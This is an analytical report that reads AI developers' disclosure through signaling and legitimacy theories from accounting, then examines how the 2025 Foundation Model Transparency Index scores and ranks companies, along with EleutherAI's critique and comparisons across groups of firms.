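# AI developers' transparency scores and safety ratings, read against legitimacy and signaling theories of disclosure

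## Two theories of why firms disclose, and what each predicts for AI developers

Companies that develop large AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, publish a good deal about their work. Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Much of this disclosure is voluntary, and companies differ in how much they publish.

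Some outside bodies give AI developers disclosure scores, which measure how much a company has made public, regardless of what the information shows. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, does this with 100 yes-or-no indicators. Others give practice ratings, which assess how well a company manages risk. A panel of experts does this for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A customer or legislator who has only the disclosure score will be tempted to use it as a practice rating, reasoning that a company that manages risk well has no reason to withhold information.

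How to interpret a high disclosure score depends on why companies disclose. Accounting researchers have debated this for decades, mostly over profits and pollution, and have two rival theories. According to signaling theory, also called voluntary disclosure theory, firms with good performance disclose it because weaker firms cannot credibly copy them. A high score would then be evidence of good conduct. According to legitimacy theory, firms disclose to appear in line with what society expects, especially when that appearance is under threat, so a high score may be evidence of trouble.

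Much depends on whether a firm's disclosure is hard or soft. A hard disclosure is a specific statement that an outsider could check and that would be costly to fake, such as a developer's report that its model completed 12 of 40 named hacking tasks, with a description of the set-up. A soft disclosure is a statement of values, aims or intentions that any firm could make regardless of its conduct, such as a developer's statement that it takes misuse seriously.

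### Signals that cost the weak more

The oldest part of signaling theory comes from the labor market. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers who cannot observe a worker's productivity before hiring could infer it from something the worker chooses, such as education. He concluded that education can separate good workers from bad ones only if it costs good workers less to acquire.

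His example has two groups. A worker in Group I produces 1 for the employer and a worker in Group II produces 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y*, in money and effort together, but costs a Group II worker only *y*/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of education belongs to Group II, and so pays such people 2 and everyone else 1. A Group I worker nets 1 without schooling and 2 − *y\** with it, so he stays out of school if *y\** is above 1. A Group II worker nets 1 without schooling and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so he goes to school if *y\** is below 2. For any *y\** between 1 and 2, workers sort themselves as the employer expected, so the employer never sees evidence against the belief. Education sorts workers in this example but does not make them more productive.

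If the diploma took both groups the same money and effort to earn, every worker would face the same trade-off and make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Soft disclosure is the extreme case. Stating a commitment to safety takes almost nothing from either a careful developer or a careless one, so a reader cannot use the statement to tell them apart. Inviting an outside team to attack a model before release and publishing what the team finds comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, because the careless developer has more to lose from the findings.

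Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others, because people with more of one ability may acquire it more easily, while another ability may make no difference. Safety tests have the same problem. A developer with good safeguards can easily get a clean result, but so can one whose model is too weak to do any harm, so the result alone does not distinguish between them.

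Spence also built his model for sellers who come to market too rarely to have a reputation to protect. AI developers are few, and they repeatedly release models to much the same audience, which can compare last year's statements with this year's conduct. Reputation can therefore make a developer's statement somewhat credible when the same statement from a one-time seller would not be, but only if someone makes that comparison.

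### Why silence counts against a firm

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) reaches a similar result by a different argument, which he distinguishes from Spence's. In his main case, disclosure is free for everyone. The result depends on the buyer being able to check the seller's statement afterward, so the seller can withhold information but cannot lie.

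His example is a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. Suppose the seller labels a box as holding at least six. A sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabeled box is empty. The seller knows that buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what he has told them, so his best course is to print the true number. This holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitor to expose him.

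Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, then in equilibrium the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only what is very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

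Economists call this process unraveling. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its own quality while buyers know only the spread. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would value each at the average, 50, so firms above 50 would gain by disclosing. The firms still silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too, followed by those above 12.5, and so on until only the worst firm had nothing to gain. On this account, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

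No industry discloses everything, and several of the conditions for full disclosure are doubtful for AI developers. One condition is that claims can be verified. Grossman notes that anyone can check the weight of a diamond, but nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because the doctor has not defined "best." Claims that a model is "safe" or "responsibly developed" can't be checked for the same reason.

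The buyer must also notice when data is withheld, which Milgrom makes an explicit condition. An outsider who does not know which tests a developer could have run cannot tell that results are missing. A fixed list of questions helps because every company faces the same items, and outsiders can see which ones a company left unanswered.

Grossman ranks qualities by what buyers will pay for them, and his argument requires everyone to agree on that ranking. But if a test showed that a model was expert at finding software flaws, some customers would pay more for it, while a regulator might want it kept off the market. A developer that doesn't disclose its result may be hiding strength from the regulator or weakness from customers, and outsiders can't tell which through skepticism alone.

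When buyers cannot easily verify quality, Grossman suggests that a seller can instead offer a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. If the warranty offers less than full cover, buyers may suspect that the seller expects the car to fail. The nearest counterpart for an AI developer would be a binding promise to pay for specified harms that its model causes. Imitating such a promise would cost a careless developer much more than imitating a description of testing.

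### What keeps firms quiet: proprietary cost and doubt

The best-known explanation for silence among good firms is that disclosure can harm a firm however good its conduct, for instance by helping competitors or litigants. This harm is called proprietary cost. A developer that describes its training data may help a rival build a similar model and a copyright holder prepare a lawsuit, even if the developer chose the data with great care.

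Verrecchia (1983) put a fixed cost of this kind into the disclosure model, and unraveling stops partway. Keep quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let a firm that discloses pay a cost *c*. Buyers value a firm that discloses at its true quality, and value silent firms at the average quality of the silent group. Call the quality of the firm that is just indifferent *t*. If it discloses, it ends up with *t* − *c*. If it stays silent, it joins a group spread evenly from 0 to *t*, which buyers value at *t*/2. Setting the two equal:

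*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

Every firm better than 2*c* discloses and every firm worse stays silent.

| Cost of disclosing (*c*) | Firms that disclose | Share of all firms | Value of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 100% | None is silent |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | 40% | 30 |
| 50 | None | 0% | 50 |

Silence is still bad news in this model, but how bad depends on the cost of disclosure, *c*. When *c* is 10, only the lowest-quality firms stay silent. When *c* is 30, some better-than-average firms stay silent too. A firm of quality 55, for example, would be left with 25 if it disclosed, but gets 30 by staying silent.

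Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, restates Verrecchia's result that the threshold for disclosure rises with its cost, and his later result that, at a given cost, the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise. This is because withholding precise information does a firm more damage. Applied to AI, this means that developers, even those with good results, should be less likely to disclose results from rough and disputed safety tests than from tests whose results everyone trusts.

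Differences in disclosure costs can also make a ranking by disclosure place a weaker developer above a stronger one. Suppose one developer has quality 50 and a cost of 10, another has quality 55 and a cost of 30, and buyers know both costs. The weaker developer discloses because its quality is above its threshold of 20, while the stronger one stays silent because its quality is below its threshold of 60. Both behave as signaling theory predicts, but ranking them by disclosure would put them in the wrong order. Costs could plausibly differ in this way, since a developer at the technical frontier probably has more secrets worth stealing than one a year behind, and a company in the middle of a lawsuit has more to fear from candid disclosure.

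Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, defined proprietary information as any information whose release could alter a firm's future earnings, measured before senior managers' pay. He then asked why managers also withhold nonproprietary information, such as an earnings forecast whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. One of the explanations that later researchers took from him is that investors may not know whether a manager has the information. If some firms have nothing to report, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

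Suppose that disclosure in the same model is free again, but only half of the firms know their own quality and buyers can't tell which half. A silent firm may now simply not know its quality, so the threshold settles at about 41 instead of falling to zero. If nine firms in ten know their quality, the threshold drops to about 24. This disadvantages the firms that don't know their quality. Their quality averages 50, but when half of the firms are informed, buyers value them at about 41 because they can't be distinguished from firms concealing low quality.

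Safety testing fits this pattern closely. An outsider who finds no result for a test of help with biological weapons cannot tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result. A developer that tests in private and publishes only good results does better than one that does not test, so developers still have an incentive to test but a weaker incentive to publish what they find. A list of the tests a developer ran would also be informative, even without results, because it would rule out the innocent explanation for a missing result, that the test was never run.

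Signaling theory gives less guidance on how competition affects disclosure. In models where a rival is still deciding whether to enter the market, stronger competition goes with more disclosure, but in models where both firms already sell in the market, it goes with less. The AI industry has both established sellers and new entrants, so neither result applies directly.

### Disclosure as a defense of standing

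The firms in these models care only about the price that buyers put on them. Legitimacy theory covers a wider audience. According to *Environmental disclosures in the annual report* (2002), its premise is that a company that wants to keep operating must act within the bounds of what society considers acceptable. Regulators, journalists, employees and neighbors all help set those bounds, and most of them never buy anything from the company.

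*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), the standard account of legitimacy, treats it as a general perception that an organization's actions are desirable or proper by the norms of the society around it. Because legitimacy is a perception, an organization can keep it despite breaking the norms if nobody notices, or lose it to a bad rumor despite following them. Suchman distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the organization being so familiar and comprehensible that people take it for granted. An AI developer has pragmatic legitimacy with customers who find its model useful and moral legitimacy with people who believe it acts responsibly. No developer is close to having cognitive legitimacy, which would require that people no longer think to ask whether a private company should be building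 such systems.

Suchman also describes two schools of research that often conflict and that lead to different expectations about disclosure. Writers in the strategic school take the manager's point of view and study how organizations use symbols to win support. If they are right, a company in difficulty should publish more than its peers. Writers in the institutional school study cultural pressures that act on a whole sector, largely regardless of what any one manager intends. Under those pressures, companies should come to publish similar documents, since one without a safety framework would look odd. Accounting researchers who use legitimacy theory mostly take the strategic view, but the institutional view can explain why several developers adopt similar documents at about the same time without changing their conduct.

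*Introduction* (Deegan, 2002), which opens a journal issue on social and environmental reporting, applied legitimacy theory to managers' decisions about what to report. A company whose conduct falls short of what people expect, or appears to, can change its conduct, change what people believe about that conduct, or turn their attention to something else. Disclosure is useful for all three, so the theory predicts that companies will disclose more when their legitimacy is threatened.

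Legitimacy theory predicts *soft* disclosure in particular because a company can publish a statement of values immediately, while repairing its conduct takes months or years. Until the repair is done, the hard facts are still the ones that caused the problem. A statement of values contains no figures for critics to check, and it addresses the audience's real question, which is whether the company shares its concerns. The theory does not rule out hard disclosure, since a company that has repaired its conduct has every reason to publish the numbers. Its prediction of soft disclosure is strongest for firms whose conduct is poor and not yet repaired.

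Some evidence for this mechanism comes from outside business. *Acquiring Organizational Legitimacy through Illegitimate Actions* uses interviews, archives and direct observation to study eight controversial and possibly unlawful actions by members of two social movement organizations. Spokespersons shifted attention from the actions to goals that a broad public endorsed, which was easier when the organization had a conventional structure and kept it separate from the offending activities. The organizations ended up with more support from important groups. Eight actions by two protest organizations are a narrow base for claims about technology companies, but they do show that organizations use the tactic the theory describes and that it can succeed.

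Legitimacy theory's weakness is its looseness. Deegan found it useful but judged it relatively under-developed as a theory of managerial behavior, and after seventeen years of steady use called for a "makeover" in *Legitimacy theory* (2019). A large company faces some criticism in almost any month, so a researcher who sees disclosure go up can nearly always find a threat to explain it afterward. For a fair test, the researcher has to name the threat before looking at the disclosure and compare firms that faced it with firms that did not.

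### What studies of pollution found

Researchers have tested the two theories against each other most directly on industrial pollution. The US government's Toxics Release Inventory records what plants release, so researchers can measure a company's performance without relying on what it chooses to put in its own reports.

Studies bearing on the two theories reached opposite results. Patten (2002) compared the toxic releases of 131 US companies, adjusted for size, with the environmental disclosure in their annual reports and found that the dirtier companies disclosed more, as legitimacy theory predicts. Clarkson and colleagues (2008) studied 191 US firms in five heavily polluting industries and found that the cleaner firms disclosed more, as signaling theory predicts.

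The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the difference in their results. Patten read annual reports. Clarkson and colleagues read separate environmental reports and company websites, where firms have more freedom over what to include, and scored them on an index that gave most of its points to hard items. That index favors firms with good figures to publish. But they also found soft claims of environmental commitment among firms whose standing was under threat, which signaling theory does not explain.

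Hummel and Schlick (2016) proposed that signaling theory explains disclosure by good performers and legitimacy theory explains disclosure by poor ones. They argued that good performers publish hard disclosure to set themselves apart, while poor performers publish soft disclosure to protect their standing and obscure the facts. Their data, from mainly European companies in several industries, supported the proposal.

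If they are right, any measure that adds hard and soft items together is difficult to interpret. A firm that publishes eight hard statements and two soft ones would score ten, and so would a firm that publishes one hard statement and nine soft ones. Across many firms, such a total could rise as performance improves, fall as performance improves or show no relation to it, depending on which items the scorer included.

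How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Toxic releases are measured in pounds, but there is no agreed unit for the risk from an AI model, and outsiders have no register of AI developers' conduct as uniform as the one for chemical plants. A researcher who wanted to repeat the pollution studies on AI developers would have to use expert judgment instead of measurements, and would have perhaps a dozen companies to study, compared with well over a hundred in the pollution studies.

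### What each theory predicts for AI developers

Legitimacy theory predicts more disclosure after a scandal, and the disclosure model can predict it too, so a rise in disclosure alone would not show which theory is right. Suppose a serious incident somewhere in the industry makes buyers care twice as much about quality, so that each point is worth 2 instead of 1. The indifferent firm now satisfies 2*t* − *c* = *t*, and the threshold falls from 2*c* to *c*. With a cost of 30, firms with quality between 30 and 60 begin to disclose.

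The theories differ, however, on which firms disclose more and what they publish. In the disclosure model, the next-best firms start disclosing, and they publish hard information. In legitimacy theory, the company in trouble increases its disclosure first, and most of what it adds is soft. Lawsuits widen the difference because they raise proprietary cost. Signaling theory therefore predicts that a company facing a lawsuit will publish fewer checkable facts, even as its public relations office writes more.

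Developers that present themselves as especially careful pose a similar problem. Signaling theory predicts that they will disclose a lot if they really are careful. But legitimacy theory also predicts a lot of disclosure, whatever the actual practice, from a company whose reputation, recruitment and influence all rest on a claim to be careful, because it has more legitimacy to lose than its competitors. Such a company's place at the top of a disclosure ranking therefore doesn't favor either theory, and the content of its disclosures is better evidence than the amount.

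A weak relation between disclosure scores and practice ratings is similarly ambiguous, because legitimacy theory predicts it and so does signaling theory if proprietary costs vary enough between companies. Only a clear relation, positive or negative, would favor one theory over the other.

The last column of the table marks the predictions that the two theories share, which cannot separate them.

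| Question | Signaling theory | Legitimacy theory | Shared prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses most? | Developers with the best practice, unless their proprietary cost is high | Developers under the most scrutiny, and those with the most standing to lose | Shared for a developer that is both well run and closely watched |
| Is it hard or soft? | Hard from strong performers; weak ones stay silent or offer soft statements | Mostly soft, above all from weak performers | Shared for weak performers, which publish few hard facts; not shared for strong ones |
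| What happens after a threat? | More hard disclosure from the next-best developers; less from any that face lawsuits | More soft disclosure, first from the developer under threat | Shared that the total rises; not shared on who adds to it or with what |
| Do disclosure scores track practice? | Yes, though weakly if proprietary costs differ a lot | No, or in reverse | Shared if the relation is weak; not shared if it is clearly positive or clearly negative |

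## Counting disclosures: how the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores and ranks developers

Testing any of these predictions starts with a count of what each developer discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) provides one for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems built into chatbots and many other products. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published its third edition on December 9, 2025, and announced it in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a news item from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. That edition is still the latest, and the Brazilian business press was reporting its results as current in October 2026, in Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

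In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, Wan, Klyman and colleagues explain how they built the index and what each company scored. The scores cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they don't apply to later releases.

### How a company gets its score

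The index had 100 indicators in 2025. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators covered what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 "model" indicators covered the model itself, including its design, abilities and risk tests, and how the company released it. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators covered who uses the model after release, what the company forbids and how it watches for misuse.

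After outside reviewers had checked the indicators, the team approached 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 indicators within four weeks, or up to six on request. They could include facts they had never published, and these counted. The team chose six of the others for their importance and wrote their reports itself, using websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings. The remaining ten, which include Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score. One company told the team that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell mainly to other businesses, although the three highest scorers are all such firms.

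For the six reports it wrote, the team also searched with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, and people checked what the agent retrieved. On average, the agent found information that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. Public information is evidently hard to find even for specialists, so a company that leaves the searching to others risks scoring zero for information it has published.

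Two members of the team then independently scored every indicator for every company, and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 pairs of decisions. Some of that agreement would have come from chance, because most answers were "no." Companies averaged about 31 points at this stage, and two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. The actual scorers agreed far more often than that, but still had to settle 138 decisions, or ten to eleven per company, by discussion.

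Finally, the team sent all 13 companies their provisional scores and gave them one week for a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained the most, at 19 points. A few of the changes came from the team's own efforts to apply its criteria consistently, but most came from what companies told it.

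Almost a quarter of the average final score therefore comes from the response stage. A company that doesn't answer the team's emails misses those points, however open it is elsewhere. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort matters a good deal, since companies that engaged more with the index scored considerably higher.

### One indicator, two answers

One upstream indicator covers the hardware used for a model's final training run. A developer earns the point only if it discloses both the type and the amount of the main hardware. AI21 Labs and Meta, which each wrote their own report, gave different kinds of answers.

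AI21 Labs earned the point by disclosing both the type and number of chips used to train its Jamba model: about 1,500 Nvidia and Google chips, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. Meta reported that training Llama 4 had taken 7.38 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips, but it did not earn the point because it didn't give the number of chips. The same total fits 1,000 chips running for ten months or 10,000 running for one. Meta could have earned the point by supplying the number during the response stage, as it had for an earlier model in 2024, when it reported using 16,000 chips.

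The scorers applied the definition correctly, but the result is a little odd. AI21 Labs did not say how long its chips ran, so its answer reveals little about how much computation went into the model. Meta's answer reveals much more, but neither company earned the separate point for total training computation. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, earned that point.

A yes-or-no score also hides changes in precision. AI21 Labs earned the same point in 2025 for a vaguer answer than in 2024, when it gave exact counts of 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips for its previous model. The scoring notes set a minimum precision for some answers, and it can be low. The older version of the indicator on training data size, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, required only one significant figure, so a developer could write "4 trillion tokens" (word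 fragments) for anything between 3.5 and 4.5 trillion. Even so, only five of the 13 companies earned the data-size point in 2025.

### The 2025 ranking

| Rank | Company | Model scored | Who wrote the report | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| 2 | Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| 3 | AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| 4 | Anthropic | Claude 4 | FMTI team | 46 |
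| 5 | Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| 6 | Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| 7 | OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| 8 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | FMTI team | 32 |
| 9 | Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| 10 | Alibaba | Qwen 3 | FMTI team | 26 |
| 11 | Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | FMTI team | 18 |
| 12= | Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | FMTI team | 14 |
| 12= | xAI | Grok 3 | FMTI team | 14 |

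The mean score is 40.69, but IBM and the two companies behind it pull it upward, and the median is OpenAI's 35. One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. Those figures appear to be errors, because the published mean can be reproduced only with 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta, along with the 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba on the results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

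Companies disclosed least about what went into their models.

| Domain | Indicators | Mean score | Mean as a share | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 9.2 | 27% | 0 | 34 |
| Model | 30 | 13.8 | 46% | 5 | 28 |
| Downstream | 36 | 17.8 | 49% | 7 | 33 |

Upstream scores range from zero for Midjourney and Mistral to full marks for IBM. The only upstream fact that a large majority of companies disclosed was the supplier of their computing power, which nine of the 13 named.

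Every company earned a point on each of four indicators, which cover the terms of use, the log of changes to the model, who may use it and what they may use it for. Customers need most of this information to use the product, and terms of use also help a company defend itself in court. These four points make up more than a quarter of the 14 that Midjourney and xAI each received.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but none of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with those tests. A model that has already seen the test questions may simply remember the answers, so the results are harder to trust without this information.

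### What a point means

A company earns a point for publishing a fact, whatever the fact is. IBM's report gives its model's scores on tests for seven kinds of harm, all between 0.81 and 0.87, where higher is better. Scores of 0.3 would have earned the same point. A developer that discloses wasteful water use scores the same on that indicator as one that discloses modest use, and higher than one that uses little water but doesn't disclose it.

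A missing point is equally weak evidence of bad practice. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but it did not earn the point for this because it did not disclose key terms of the program. OpenAI described its program at length and earned the point.

Every indicator also carries the same weight, as the index's makers confirmed in a reply to a reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter that covered the 2023 launch. A developer earns one point for disclosing how much water training consumed, and one point for evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the risk point in 2025.

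Equal weights are simple, and any other weights would be open to argument. But equal weights still imply a judgment about importance, because a topic with more indicators has more influence on the total. The 2025 index has nine indicators on computing and five on risks, so computing counts for nearly twice as much. A reader who cares mainly about safety might look only at the ten indicators on risks and on safeguards built into the model. On those ten, OpenAI would rise from seventh place to joint second, and Writer would fall from second to sixth.

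A company can also earn a point without supplying the information. If it doesn't have the information, for example because a cloud provider ran its training, it can say so and name who does. When a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point if the company clearly states the obligation. AI21 Labs, however, earned no points for its response on environmental impact, which pointed to its providers' carbon offset programs.

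Dye explains silence by arguing that a firm hiding bad news can pass for one with nothing to report, which is a good reason for this rule. If a firm says it lacks the information and names whoever has it, readers can more easily tell the two kinds of firm apart, and a journalist or regulator knows where to ask next.

A high score can overstate how much the public has learned. Writer has full marks for usage data, a group of five indicators that includes the amount of usage. Yet Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and that Writer and IBM say they lack this information from the businesses that deploy their models. Writer presumably earned some of its usage points by explaining this gap. Under the exception for contracts, a developer that agreed to a secrecy clause could also score better than one that chose to withhold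 the same fact.

A developer that openly declines to disclose information gets no point for that indicator, the same score as if it had left the answer blank. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 indicators. These admissions are still useful to readers because they show that the company understood the question and chose not to answer.

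The index also awards points for both hard and soft disclosures. The number of chips used in a training run is a hard disclosure, at least in principle, because a supplier's records could contradict it, whereas a roadmap for future models is a soft one because it states intent. Nine companies earned the roadmap point, while only IBM earned the point for publishing the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Hard and soft disclosures count equally toward the total, a problem that Hummel and Schlick's findings on pollution reporting suggest any combined score would have.

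### EleutherAI's critique and the 2025 changes

Within weeks of the index's launch in October 2023, Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product and mislabeled this as transparency. They published the critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own models openly. They had a stake in the result, which they disclosed, because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, an openly released model that they believed the index had marked down unfairly.

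Researchers usually call a model transparent if they can obtain the model, its training data and its tests to check the developer's claims. By EleutherAI's count, access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and training data was worth only 3 of the index's 100 points. A project that put research openness first could score as low as 30. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48. It received half the points for methods and basic properties, although in EleutherAI's view OpenAI had revealed nothing of substance about how it built the model.

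The index team answered some of this criticism in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, saying that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. The reply therefore supports the critics more than the index, since only one of the six points depended on releasing the weights.

The 2025 edition partly answers this objection. Earlier editions had no clear standard for when outsiders could reproduce a test, and the team now requires the code and prompts. Under that rule, two companies earned the point for tests of ability, one for tests of risk and none for tests of safeguards. OpenAI and five other companies now receive no points for basic information about their models. Still, by a generous count, only seven of the 100 indicators cover what researchers mean by openness: the weights, the training code,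 access to the data, a description of the data good enough to replicate it, and the three kinds of reproducible test.

The team has also moved toward the view of critics at EleutherAI, who had argued that the index really evaluates corporations and should say so. Wan and colleagues now present the focus on companies as the index's distinctive strength, and they added indicators on a company's organization chart, plans and outside oversight. The new description is more accurate, but the change doesn't make the total score a better guide to whether outsiders can check a developer's claims.

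EleutherAI also found factual errors. The index recorded BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, although the project's paper, linked at the start of the model's documentation, named the owner. EleutherAI rescored the model at 85 points. It had an interest in that number, but this type of error is plausible. Two years later, the index team compared its human searchers with an AI agent and found that the humans regularly overlooked public information. Adding the agent probably reduced but did not eliminate such errors in 2025.

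Critics argued that some questions were unfair to smaller developers. A company that rents computing power might never learn how much energy its training used, so it could lose points for something outside its control. The new rule on naming whoever holds the information addresses this objection.

A harder problem is that developers could game the index. In the 2023 edition, at least one developer satisfied each of 82 indicators. In the exchange on AI Snake Oil, the index's makers took this as encouraging evidence that most indicators were achievable. EleutherAI saw it as a recipe for "transparency-washing," since a company could reach 82 by copying what others had written. The critics called the index "a mostly pay-to-win game" that favors companies with enough staff to write a paragraph for each question.

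Both readings fit the index's purpose, because it was always meant to influence developers as well as measure them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that launched it, aims to encourage developers to share more. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hoped that the ranking would motivate companies to improve. But once companies try to raise their scores, the scores become a less reliable measure of how they would otherwise behave. The launch paper acknowledges that companies can turn transparency into a game.

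The team's main defense in 2025 was to make points harder to earn. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, and phrases as broad as "text generation" could count. Now a developer must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The team also gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, which made the reports easier to compare but also made it easier for companies to tailor their answers to what the scorers wanted. Almost every answer in IBM's report follows the sample's format.

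The pay-to-win objection is strongest for soft indicators, such as those that require a policy, because a company can copy a competitor's wording and change nothing else. It is fairly weak for hard indicators, such as the cost of a model. If a company publishes that cost only to gain a point, the public still learns it. IBM put its figure at about $10 million, and a competitor could not copy that answer without either revealing its own cost or lying.

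Several of the critics' objections still stand. Every indicator has the same weight, and some topics earn more than one point. For instance, a company can earn one point for publishing a risk test and another for publishing its code. Scorers also still ask whether a developer discloses a way to detect content its model generated. EleutherAI warned in 2023 that no reliable method existed for text, and that asking for one could lead companies to present ineffective detectors as dependable.

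The critics also wanted the index to show its uncertainty and report how much scores changed after companies responded. The 2025 paper reports the average change but gives no error bars. The number of disagreements between scorers allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If a coin toss had settled each of the ten or eleven disputed decisions per company, a typical total would have moved by one or two points. That is enough to make the order of Google and Amazon, or of DeepSeek and Meta, uncertain, but far too little to affect IBM's lead or the gap between the top three and everyone else. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out mistakes that both scorers made and information that nobody found.

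The team later sought advice on the 2025 indicators from outside reviewers, including Lambert, the critique's first author and one of the team's strongest critics. His involvement does not mean he endorses the result.

### The scorers' ties to the companies

Klyman, one of the paper's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, before the index came out. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that all scores were final by then, that he took no part in the project afterward and that Bommasani independently reviewed his work. The published timeline can't confirm the order of events because it says only that scores were finalized during a phase that ran from September to December and also included validation and writing. Google finished fifth, five points behind Anthropic and two ahead of Amazon, so a small bias could have changed its rank but not its place in the middle group.

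The two Stanford centers that house the index also have partnerships with Google and with IBM, which finished first by 23 points. The authors state that these relationships did not affect the results. Readers can examine the basis for the scores in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which collects the reports for all 13 companies.

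## Which firms disclose more, and when: comparisons across companies and years

The 13 companies in the 2025 index differ in who buys their models, whether they release the models openly and how much public scrutiny they face, so comparing them allows a rough test of the two theories. Wan and colleagues compared several groups of companies, and the table shows group averages calculated from the companies' final scores. The last column leaves out IBM, whose score of 95 raises the average of every group it belongs to.

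| First group | Second group | Average scores | First minus second | Same, without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business-facing (4) | All others (9) | 68 and 29 | +39 | +30 |
| Openly released model (5) | Closed model (8) | 50 and 35 | +15 | +4 |
| Signed the EU code, at least in part (8) | Did not sign (5) | 45 and 34 | +11 | +4 |
| Frontier Model Forum member (5) | Non-member (8) | 38 and 42 | −4 | +4 |
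| Established technology company (6) | Startup (7) | 41 and 40 | +1 | −10 |
| Wrote its own report (7) | Index team wrote the report (6) | 54 and 25 | +29 | +22 |

With so few companies, a single one can change the result of a comparison. Wan and colleagues class xAI as an established company because it now includes the social network X. If xAI counted as a startup, established companies would lead startups by 9 points instead of 1. Without IBM, only two of the gaps stay above 20 points: between business-facing companies and the rest, and between companies that wrote their own reports and those that did not.

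### What business customers ask for

Wan and colleagues count a developer as business-facing if it offers programmers direct access to its model but has no app in Google's app store. The four that qualify, AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer, average 68 points, compared with 30 for companies that serve both markets and 22.5 for Meta and Midjourney, which mainly serve consumers. The gap is widest for disclosures about what goes into a model, where business-facing companies earn about five times as many points as the others.

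One explanation is that businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they want to know where the training data came from and how the developer tested the model. Most consumers could do little with that information. IBM's advertising appeals to these businesses by contrasting its models with others trained on pirated data.

This fits signaling theory, because a purchasing department with a list of questions is more likely to notice missing information than someone using a chatbot on a phone. But the comparison doesn't measure how well these four companies manage risk, so it can't show whether better-run companies disclose more. The result is harder to explain with legitimacy theory, which would predict a lot of disclosure from a company with a huge public audience. Meta has billions of users, yet it scored 31. A defender of the theory could reply that Meta addresses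 the public through advertisements and speeches, which the index does not score.

Amazon fits neither account well. It sells its model to businesses but scored only 39, far below the other three and close to Google's score, so having business customers evidently isn't enough to produce a high score.

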